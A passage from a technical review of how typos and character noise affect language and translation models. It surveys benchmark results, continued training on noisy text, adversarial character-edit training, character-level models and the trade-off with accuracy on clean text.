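| Korean | Missing one key turns 한 ("han") into 하 ("ha") | Computers usually store the whole syllable as one character, so a substitution can change three letters at once |
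| Japanese | 橋 ("bridge") and 箸 ("chopsticks") are both "hashi" | Real errors often come from converting sounds into characters, as in Chinese |

To make typos in Korean, a program could break each syllable into its letters, edit one letter and put the syllable back together. For Japanese, it could type the sounds into an input method and choose a wrong suggestion. Arabic needs substitutions that favour letters differing only in their dots, and Hindi needs edits that treat a consonant and its vowel sign as a pair.

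The MulTypo generator covers keyboards for Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, but *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* uses it only to test models, not to train them. Its rules also suit some scripts better than others. Readers judged about ten of its 15 sentences natural in Hebrew, nine in Hindi and six in Arabic and Tamil.

Training results for other scripts are mixed. Training on noisy text helped with artificially damaged Coptic text but made no significant difference on real Thai tweets. It helped to correct scanned Uzbek text only when the training errors imitated those in the scans.

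## Continued training of large language models on noisy text

Large language models learn from web text, which contains many typos, so they may learn to read misspellings without special training. Whether further training on noisy text is worthwhile depends on how much typos still reduce these models' performance.

### How robust the models already are

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, in up to twelve languages. The tasks were sentence inference, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic word problems and translation. Its keyboard-based generator, MulTypo, put typos into the questions but not into the instructions, and it left numbers alone. The table shows how much of their average score the instruction-tuned models lost when 10% of the words had a typo, with the loss in points in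 brackets:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

In the Gemma and OLMo families, larger models lose a smaller share of their score, but mostly because they start from higher scores. The number of points lost hardly changes with model size. Neither measure is ideal, since a small model that often guesses has few points to lose.

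The language of the text matters at least as much as the size of the model. The Gemma models lost nothing in English and 1.5% in German, but 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text without making the models more robust. On arithmetic, the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 when 40% of the words had typos. The tuned models often lost at least as many points as the untuned ones, though they also started from higher scores. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between clean and noisy text either.

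Typos did more damage in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, which also allowed them in numbers. When 10% of the words had typos, Qwen3.5-9B's score on arithmetic problems fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key slips and to 56.9% with swaps. Newer models were not clearly more robust. Over four tasks, key slips lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.0 points and that of GPT-5.4, which is about two years newer, by 9.3. Scale helped on the arithmetic problems, where swaps lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 28 points and that of a 70-billion-parameter model by 13. But *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation between model size and robustness.

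Zhu and colleagues traced the damage to the way typos break words into unfamiliar pieces. Filler words such as "um" also make a prompt longer, but they did almost no harm. They then tried to undo the damage inside the models. Restoring only the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each piece of the text, lowered accuracy further in three of four models. Restoring the vectors of the correct words as well recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three of the four. This repair requires already having the clean text.

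### Translation models that became robust unasked

Peters and Martins measured how much robustness translation models had gained without noise training. They altered between 10% and 100% of the words in a text and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source text and a human translation. They then fitted a straight line to estimate how many points a model would lose if every word had an error. These are the estimates for English to French:

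| Model | Clean score | Swap | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (0.2 billion parameters) | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion) | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower (7 billion) | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (size unknown) | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

The four models are almost equally good on clean text, but errors hurt OPUS far more than the others. The developers of the three open models used no technique designed for robustness.

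Size does not fully explain the difference. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB was nearly as robust as the larger one. But M2M, another multilingual model of about the same size as the smaller NLLB, did almost as badly as OPUS. The training data could be the reason, but Peters and Martins did not test this.

The ranking was similar on real social media posts, mostly from Twitter, for which cleaned versions exist. In the English posts, about 7% of the words were nonstandard. When the models translated the original posts rather than the cleaned ones into German, the estimated quality fell by 6.5 points for OPUS and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. A spelling corrector also helps robust models less. When at least half of the words had artificial errors, correcting the text first improved OPUS by more than 40 points but made GPT-3.5 slightly worse.

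### Scrambled words

*Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested language models on restoring heavily scrambled sentences and answering questions about scrambled passages. GPT-4 handled such text almost perfectly, while most other models of the time did much worse.

Few English words become ambiguous when their inner letters are scrambled. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, searched the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, for words that become identical if the order of their inner letters is ignored, such as "form" and "from". They found only 1,372 among 1.09 million different words. When they hid these words and had BERT choose between the candidates, it chose the right one in 96.6% of 2.55 million sentences. The rest of each sentence was unscrambled, so this task is easier than reading fully scrambled text.

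But language models may rarely need the context. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that they recover the meaning of a scrambled word mainly from its letters. This fits the corpus count, since the letters alone nearly always identify the word.

### Predicting the next word after a typo

Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, tried to make already trained models more robust. They used GPT-2 XL, Pythia, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The extra training used ordinary, unlabeled web pages, so it was not specific to any one task.

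Half of the pages stayed clean. For each of the others, a program drew an error rate between 0% and 100% and applied one random edit each to that share of the words. The edits were insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, and the swapped letters did not have to be adjacent.

A language model normally trains by predicting each piece of a text from the pieces before it. Doing this on noisy text would teach it to write typos. Kojima and colleagues therefore computed the loss only on correctly spelled words, though the model still receives the misspelled ones as input.

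For those words, the model learns to predict what the original model would have predicted from the clean text:

`L = −(1/N) Σ_j Σ_v P_original(v | clean text before j) · log P_θ(v | noisy text before j)`

Here j runs over the N pieces that belong to correctly spelled words, and v runs over all the pieces the model could predict next. P_original is the frozen original model and P_θ is the model in training.

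Suppose the clean text is "The whales swam in the" and the noisy copy has "whlaes". With invented probabilities and only three possible next words, the two models might predict:

| Next word | Original model, clean text | Model in training, noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| sea | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| ocean | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| pool | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The loss is −(0.6 · log 0.3 + 0.3 · log 0.2 + 0.1 · log 0.5), or 1.27. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the right-hand column matched the middle one. If the next word on the web page were "ocean", ordinary training would use only −log 0.2 as its loss and raise the probability of "ocean", even if that lowered the probability of "sea". The matching loss also preserves the original model's estimate that "sea" is twice as likely as "ocean".

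This works like the consistency losses for BERT, except that the target comes from a frozen model and cannot drift during training. A second copy of a large model would take up a lot of memory, so the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains small matrices added to its layers. Switching these matrices off restores the original model. Training took 1,000 steps on about 64 million pieces of text, and each run needed a single graphics processor.

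To see which parts of the method mattered, Kojima and colleagues compared it with simpler kinds of training. The table shows the accuracy on AG News with real misspellings copied into the text:

| Further training | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary prediction on clean text | 38.3% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary prediction on noisy text | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Noisy text, skipping misspelled words | 41.0% | 48.5% |
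| Noisy text, skipping misspelled words and matching the original model | 52.4% | 80.7% |

Random guessing among four topics would score 25%, so the Llama model that scored 8.6% had probably stopped giving valid answers. Skipping the misspelled words recovered much of the lost accuracy, but only the full method scored higher than the model without continued training.

The comparison probably understates how well ordinary training can work. Even training on clean text lowered accuracy, which Kojima and colleagues attribute to small batches. The simpler methods might have done better with larger batches or a lower learning rate.

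### Real misspellings and unseen edits

The next table shows AG News accuracy before the extra training, with the change afterward in brackets. In the two columns with artificial edits, half of the words had errors. The unseen edits were a hyphen inside a word, a capital letter in a random place and a masked letter. The real misspellings came from Norvig's list of 7,841 words, and a program replaced words with their listed misspellings half of the time.

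| Model | Clean text | Edits used in training | Unseen edits | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 66.4 | 47.5 (+5.8) | 39.4 (+2.5) | 48.3 (+4.1) |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 71.1 | 64.4 (+2.5) | 59.6 (+0.5) | 63.8 (+1.4) |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 72.2 | 73.4 (+2.5) | 74.4 (+1.0) | 69.2 (+4.3) |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 86.2 | 84.3 (+2.3) | 83.7 (+1.4) | 82.6 (+1.4) |
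| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 83.3 | 78.5 (+3.6) | 78.2 (+3.1) | 77.6 (+3.1) |

The training also helped with edits the models had not seen and with real misspellings. For Llama 3, it recovered about 75% of the loss from the training edits, 61% from the unseen edits and 54% from the real misspellings. For GPT-2 XL, it recovered less than a third of the loss in each case.

Kojima and colleagues tested models on real misspellings in four classification tasks, and 17 of the 20 results showed a gain. The average gain per model ranged from 0.8 points for Gemma 2 to 3.2 for Pythia. Each test had only 1,000 texts, so a single gain of one or two points could be chance, but the overall pattern is more convincing.

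The training also made the models better at correcting typos, although it never showed them the right spelling of a misspelled word. The share of sentences from the GitHub Typo Corpus that the model restored exactly rose from 41.7% to 60.5% for Pythia, from 69.5% to 81.3% for Gemma 2, and only from 82.9% to 84.0% for Llama 3. On sentences in which half the words had scrambled inner letters, Llama 3 improved from 45.7% to 48.5%.

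Kojima and colleagues observe that larger models tend to gain less. They suggest that web text contains enough typos for a large model to learn which word each typo stands for without explicit training. The correction results fit this, but the classification results with real misspellings don't, since Llama 3, the largest model, had the second-highest average gain, at 2.7 points. With only five models from five families, it's hard to separate the effect of size from that of other differences.

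### How far a typo moves the model's predictions

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* measured robustness without using any task. The researchers gave a model a clean text and a noisy copy and compared its probabilities for the next piece of text, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

`JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)`

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they share no possible next piece. For the two columns of the whale example, it is 0.10.

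The noise replaced each character with a random one with a probability of 10%. This alters about 41% of five-letter words. For comparison, the researchers also deleted each word with a probability of 10%. They then continued training several models on text with one kind of noise or the other, updating only the top layers. These are the average divergences:

| Further training | Characters replaced | Words deleted |
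|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| On replaced characters | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| On deleted words | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Training on either character noise or deleted words nearly halved the divergence under character noise. Deleting words worked just as well, which is surprising because it teaches a model nothing about misspellings. The gain may come from something more general than learning to read typos, such as relying less on any single word. The models did not simply learn to make the same prediction for every text, since the divergence under deleted words would then have fallen much further. That divergence may have little room to fall because deleting a word removes information, while a misspelled word usually remains recognisable.

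Divergence measures how much noise changes a model's predictions, not whether those predictions are right. Without extra training, the divergence under character noise was 0.31 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.36 for the 72-billion-parameter one. If larger models make more confident predictions, a typo can shift those predictions further without changing the answer to a question.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on AG News and on film reviews, with and without character noise in the training text. The table shows how many percentage points the noise added to or took from accuracy:

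| Model and task | 5% of characters replaced | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | −3 | +2 | +5 | +13 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | −2 | −2 | −3 | +5 |
| 7 billion parameters, news | −5 | −3 | −5 | +5 |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | +1 | +5 | +6 | +19 |

Training on noise helped in every case only at the highest noise level. At that level, about 83% of five-letter words contain an error, and few people make that many errors when they write.

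### Adversarial training with small adapters

Kojima and colleagues used LoRA to save memory. *Small Data, Big Noise* combined LoRA with adversarial training, using gradients to choose one harmful character edit per sentence. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a BERT-type model, on 1,000 examples of a task in which the model has to name the relation between two words. Accuracy was about 90% on clean text. With character noise, it was as follows:

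| Training | Missing letter | Swap | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Random noise in the word vectors | 61.2% | 57.2% | 69.4% |
| Edits chosen by gradient | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Training on the edits chosen with gradients recovered between 15% and 19% of the loss. The table has no row for random character edits, so the gain may come from training on any misspelled words rather than from using gradients to choose them.

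For generative tasks, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write several variants of each training question, with paraphrases, typos and changes of style, and trained on the variant with the highest loss. They trained Llama 2 7B on 200 examples to answer questions about tweets. On test questions with missing letters, this method raised its F1 score from 51.6 to 65.6. The model had mostly become better at the task rather than more robust to typos, since its score on clean questions rose almost as much, from 68.1 to 80.8, and the gap between clean and noisy questions narrowed only from 16.5 to 15.3 points.

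The paper also reports that adversarial training helps much more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. On a small set of banking questions, it raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA and 0.9 with full fine-tuning. These tests used clean text and changes to whole words, so the result may not hold for typos. The gain with LoRA was largest on clean text, at 23.6 points, which suggests that the LoRA model trained without it had not finished learning the task.

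### What noise training still adds

Noise training probably helps a recent model very little on carefully typed English. In Kojima and colleagues' test, real misspellings at a replacement rate of 50% lowered Llama 3's score on news classification by 5.7 points. If the loss is proportional to the number of errors, misspellings in 2% of the words would lower the score by a few tenths of a point, and training would recover about half of that. At the error rates of web queries, the loss would be one or two points.

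Models that already handle noise well seem to benefit least from training on it. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* reports how often a model's most likely next token stayed the same under 10% character noise. A small amount of fine-tuning on noise raised this share by 7 to 16 percentage points for models that started below 50%, but did not help models that started above 60%.

Adding more noisy text may not help much. In *We're Calling an Intervention* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2024), language models improved on text with altered spellings after only a few additional examples, then approached a plateau. Kojima and colleagues also saw most of the improvement early in training, though accuracy kept rising slowly until the end.

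Noise training might be more useful for arithmetic and other multi-step problems, where typos still lower large models' scores by many points. None of these training experiments tested such problems. They mostly covered classification, correction, summaries and short answers, and their accuracy tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters. It is therefore unknown whether noise training would reduce the losses that Zhu and colleagues found in GPT-5.4.

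### Models that read characters or bytes

A model that reads single characters or bytes doesn't split misspelled words into unfamiliar pieces, so it might not need noise training. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* tested this by training CANINE, a character-level model, and three subword models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. All four did about equally well when words were missing.

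In a separate experiment, adding character noise to BERT's training raised the share of its score that it kept from 52% to 59%. CANINE, which reads characters, kept 70%, so reading characters seems to have helped more than training on noise. The remaining 30% loss leaves plenty of room for noise training to help.

Other evidence for smaller units is mixed. In Korean, *KOMBO* (2026) found that the performance of models reading characters or single letters declined gradually as typos increased, while subword models were highly vulnerable. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to noise. However, their byte-reading model was no better than average on English typos.

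A model may get some of the benefit without giving up subwords. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes a small language model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer but builds each subword's vector from its bytes, so subwords with similar spellings get similar vectors. On 110 pairs of prompts with and without a typo, its predictions changed less than those of a model with ordinary vectors. Keeping subwords would avoid the main drawback of byte-level models, which are much slower because they process longer sequences.

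In the search experiments, CharacterBERT gained at least as much from training on typos as ordinary BERT did, so its character-level input did not make that training unnecessary.

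## What the training costs on clean text

Most text that models process has few or no misspellings, so a small loss of accuracy on clean text can cancel out a large gain on misspelled text. The measured effects on clean text range from a loss of nearly 14 BLEU points to a slight improvement.

### Scores before and after training

The table gives translation scores in BLEU and all other scores as percent accuracy. The last two rows are for front ends, which change the input before it reaches BERT.

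| Study | Task | Model | Training noise | Clean text in training | Score on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk | German translation | charCNN | Natural errors | 63% of words | 34.79 → 25.79 (−9.00) |
| | | | Keyboard slips | Almost none | 34.79 → 32.87 (−1.92) |
| | | | Full scrambles | Almost none | 34.79 → 33.65 (−1.14) |
| | | | All three mixed | About 21% of words | 34.79 → 31.29 (−3.50) |
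| Karpukhin and colleagues | German translation | Transformer | Random edits | 60% of words | 34.20 → 33.53 (−0.67) |
| | French translation | | | | 39.61 → 39.94 (+0.33) |
| | Czech translation | | | | 27.48 → 27.09 (−0.39) |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | German translation | Similar to charCNN | Random edits | None mentioned | 31.81 → 28.27 (−3.54) |
| | | | Edits chosen by gradient | Clean sentences added | 31.81 → 31.81 (0) |
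| Ebrahimi and colleagues | News topics | Letter filters | HotFlip | Clean copy of every text | 91.73 → 92.35 (+0.62) |
| Jones and colleagues | Six language tasks | BERT | Four noisy copies of each text | One fifth of texts | 86.2 → 83.1 (−3.1) |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Film reviews | BERT | Charmer | Clean copy of every text | 92.43 → 87.20 (−5.23) |
| Kojima and colleagues | News topics | Llama 3 8B | Random edits | Half of documents | 83.3 → 83.8 (+0.5) |
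| Jones and colleagues | Six language tasks | BERT | Front end: word recogniser | – | 86.2 → 78.2 (−8.0) |
| | | | Front end: shared codes | – | 86.2 → 76.1 (−10.1) |

The Charmer-trained model makes 69% more mistakes on clean reviews than the ordinary one, though Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as minimal. The drop is small compared with the 11.5 points that BERT lost when they trained it on word substitutions. On the same reviews, BERT scored 88.53% when the word recogniser processed its input first and 83.94% with the shared codes, so Charmer training lowered clean accuracy slightly more than the recogniser did and less than the shared codes did.

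### Too little clean text

A model that rarely sees correct spelling may get worse at reading it. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that they needed clean sentences in the training data to score well on clean text. Their model trained on random edits, apparently without clean sentences, lost 3.5 points in German, 3.1 in French and 4.1 in Czech. Their model trained on chosen edits and clean sentences lost 0, 0.4 and 0.9 points.

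This explanation fits the largest loss in the table less easily, because 63% of the German words in that training set were unchanged. But Belinkov and Bisk misspelled every occurrence of each listed word, so the model almost never saw common words such as "nichts" spelled correctly.

Training on keyboard noise lowered the score on clean text by only 1.9 points, even though the noise changed nearly every word. The typos in a given word vary each time it appears, and the correct spelling resembles all of them. By contrast, a word on the natural-error list has only a few misspellings, which the model can memorise.

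Mixing natural errors with full scrambles roughly halves the share of unchanged words, to about 32%, yet the score on clean text rises from 25.79 to 32.37. So the variety of spellings seems to matter as well as the share of clean text. Neither factor explains why BERT lost accuracy in two experiments that kept a clean copy of every text.

### Words that typos make indistinguishable

If training changes "bad" to "bed" and keeps the original label, the model learns to treat two different words alike. The shared codes do this by design, so they show the cost most directly. When Jones and colleagues gave the same code to all words linked by a chain of shared typos, average accuracy on clean text was 72.7%. Grouping words more selectively raised it to 76.1%.

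The selective codes lower the score by 15.5 points on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and a single word can decide the answer. The drop is only 3.9 points on MRPC, where the model judges whether two news sentences mean the same thing.

Merging words is probably not the only way the codes reduce accuracy on clean text. The version that protects only against shuffled inner letters merges very few words, such as "form" and "from", but its clean accuracy of 81.4% is still 4.8 points below that of ordinary BERT. Rare words that have no code of their own may account for some of the gap.

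The results of adversarial training fit the same explanation. In both of their studies, Ebrahimi and colleagues excluded edits that produce a word in the model's vocabulary, and training on adversarially chosen edits reduced performance on clean text little or not at all. Charmer could make such edits, and training on them reduced performance by five points. The CLIP experiments described earlier are better evidence because they compared training with and without a rule against creating new words, and the drop was much smaller with the rule.

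Natural misspellings can cause the same confusion. If the training text sometimes has "zieht" (pulls) where the writer meant "sieht" (sees), the model may mistranslate "zieht" when it is correct. The French list consists mostly of wrong accents, homophones and verb forms, many of which are real words. Training on it lowered the score on clean text by 13.8 points, the largest drop among the three languages.

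### Limited capacity

Kojima and colleagues compared models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and did not find that larger ones lost less accuracy on clean text. Larger models should lose less if learning to read misspellings leaves fewer parameters for the task itself. Clean accuracy on news changed by between −0.5 and +0.8 points, and the smallest model was one of the two that gained most. The small HotFlip classifier also improved, while BERT, which is much larger, got worse in its two experiments.

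Limited capacity would also make a model lose more on clean text after training on several kinds of noise than after training on one. In German, Belinkov and Bisk's model lost 1.1 points after training on full scrambles, 1.9 after keyboard slips and 2.8 after a mixture of the two. The mixture also caused the largest loss in Czech, but in French the loss fell between the other two. They did not train a larger version of the model on the same noise, which would have tested the effect of capacity more directly.

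The amount of training data may matter more than the size of the model. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with noisy copies, BERT lost 7.6 points on RTE and 3.4 on MRPC, the two tasks with only a few thousand training examples. It lost 1.2 to 2.6 points on the other four. RTE has fewer than 300 test examples, so part of that loss on RTE may be chance. Still, the pattern fits Náplava and colleagues' suggestion that a model with little data struggles to learn both the task and the noise.

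### Noise as a regulariser

Noise can also improve clean accuracy. A regulariser is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting the accidents of its training data too closely. Karpukhin and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Bishop that connects added noise with regularisation. For a model with one numerical input x and a squared-error loss, the connection is

`E[ (f(x + ε) − y)² ] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² · f′(x)²`

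Here ε is small random noise with mean zero and variance σ², and f′(x) is the slope of the model's output. The last term penalises steep slopes, so the model learns to change its output less when the input changes slightly. This is only an analogy for text, because replacing a letter is not a small numerical change.

The clearest possible benefit came from HotFlip training, which lowered the error rate on clean news from 8.27% to 7.65%, or about 47 fewer mistakes in 7,600 texts. Adding noise to the character representations lowered it to 8.03%, but random flips raised it to 8.60%. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the share of characters to flip by checking accuracy on a development set, which may have favoured their method. Training translation models on random edits improved the French score but lowered the German and Czech scores, and lowered the three scores by 0.24 points on average.

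### Comparisons with a control

The noise, its rate, the share of clean text and the model all change between studies, so the table can't show how much each contributes to the loss. The studies by Belinkov and Bisk, who reported a loss of 9.00 points, and Karpukhin and colleagues, who reported 0.67, differ in all four. Even within one study, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed both the share of clean text and the way they chose edits.

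The baseline in the Charmer comparison appears to be a publicly available BERT model, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their own copies for one pass through the data. Some of the 5.2-point loss may come from this difference in training rather than from the edits.

A better control is a model given the same training on clean text. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, continued training Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic web pages, either all clean or with random character edits in about half of them. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations. In German slot filling (finding details such as a time or place in a request), the score fell from 30.8 to 28.6 after noisy training. It fell to 28.7 after clean training, so the noise explains little of the drop. Across six tasks in standard German and Italian,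 scores after noisy training ranged from 0.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher than after clean training.

Kojima and colleagues' results also show that comparing a model trained on typos only with the original model can overstate the harm the typos cause. Ordinary continued training on clean text lowered GPT-2 XL's clean accuracy on news from 66.4% to 54.1%, and the same training on noisy text lowered it to 52.5%, so most of the loss came from the continued training rather than the typos. For Llama 3, however, clean training lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 68.9%, and noisy training lowered it to 4.3%. Their full method, which matches the original model's predictions, avoided both losses. On six general English tasks, it changed no model's score by more than 1.1 points.

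*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports the most precise comparison. The researchers fine-tuned a model that makes decisions about Portuguese and English text, with and without random noise in half of the training items, and averaged the results over three runs. Training with noise changed accuracy on clean text by +0.3 points in both languages, with intervals of −0.1 to +0.8 for Portuguese and −0.2 to +0.8 for English. A loss of more than a few tenths of a point is therefore unlikely in that setting. On noisy text, accuracy rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English.

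Both of these 2026 studies left about half of the training text clean, and neither tried other proportions. The 2025 Coptic-French translation study did vary the amount of noise. Its results suggest that training with heavy noise worsens performance on clean text, but the study dealt with damaged manuscripts in a language with little training data.

### When a loss pays for itself

Suppose training lowers a model's score by C points on clean inputs and raises it by G points on misspelled ones. If a share p of the inputs are misspelled, the average score changes by pG − (1 − p)C. The training breaks even when

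`p = C / (C + G)`

Charmer training lowered accuracy on clean text by 5.23 points (C) and raised accuracy under a one-edit attack from 33.3% to 69.5%, a gain of 36.2 points (G). It breaks even when 5.23 / (5.23 + 36.2), or about 13%, of reviews are attacked. Below that share, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall.

| Defence | Misspelled inputs | C | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
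| Random edits, German translation | 2.4% of words misspelled | 0.67 | 0.22 | 75% |
| | 9.7% of words misspelled | 0.67 | 3.39 | 17% |
| Natural errors, German translation | 40% of words misspelled | 9.00 | 20.57 | 30% |
| Three mixed noises, German translation | 40% of words misspelled | 3.50 | 17.58 | 17% |
| Charmer training, film reviews | One chosen edit | 5.23 | 36.2 | 13% |
| Four noisy copies, six tasks | Beam search attack | 3.1 | 5.6 | 36% |
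| Word recogniser, six tasks | Beam search attack | 8.0 | 28.7 | 22% |
| Shared codes, six tasks | Beam search attack | 10.1 | 66.8 | 13% |

The translation figures are approximate because BLEU isn't a simple average over sentences. The figures in the two rows for natural errors are also optimistic, because the model had trained on misspellings from the same list.

A defence that loses a lot of accuracy on clean text can still be the better choice. The shared codes lose three times as much clean accuracy as training on noisy copies, but they start to improve overall accuracy at about a third of the share of attacked inputs that training on noisy copies needs. This holds only while attackers keep to the rules the codes are based on.

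For ordinary typos, the share of inputs with an error is much higher than the share of misspelled words. If 2% of words contain independent errors, about a third of 20-word sentences contain at least one. A single error is 5% of the words in such a sentence, and interpolating between the first two rows gives a gain of about 1.3 points at a 5% error rate. The training then breaks even when about 34% of inputs contain an error, which agrees with the earlier estimate of about 2% misspelled words from the same scores.

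If a mistake on an attacked text does w times as much harm as one on a clean text, the break-even share of attacks becomes C / (C + wG). With w = 10, Charmer training prevents more harm than it causes once more than 1.4% of the reviews are attacks. A spam filter might easily receive that large a share, but a program that sorts ordinary customer reviews probably would not.
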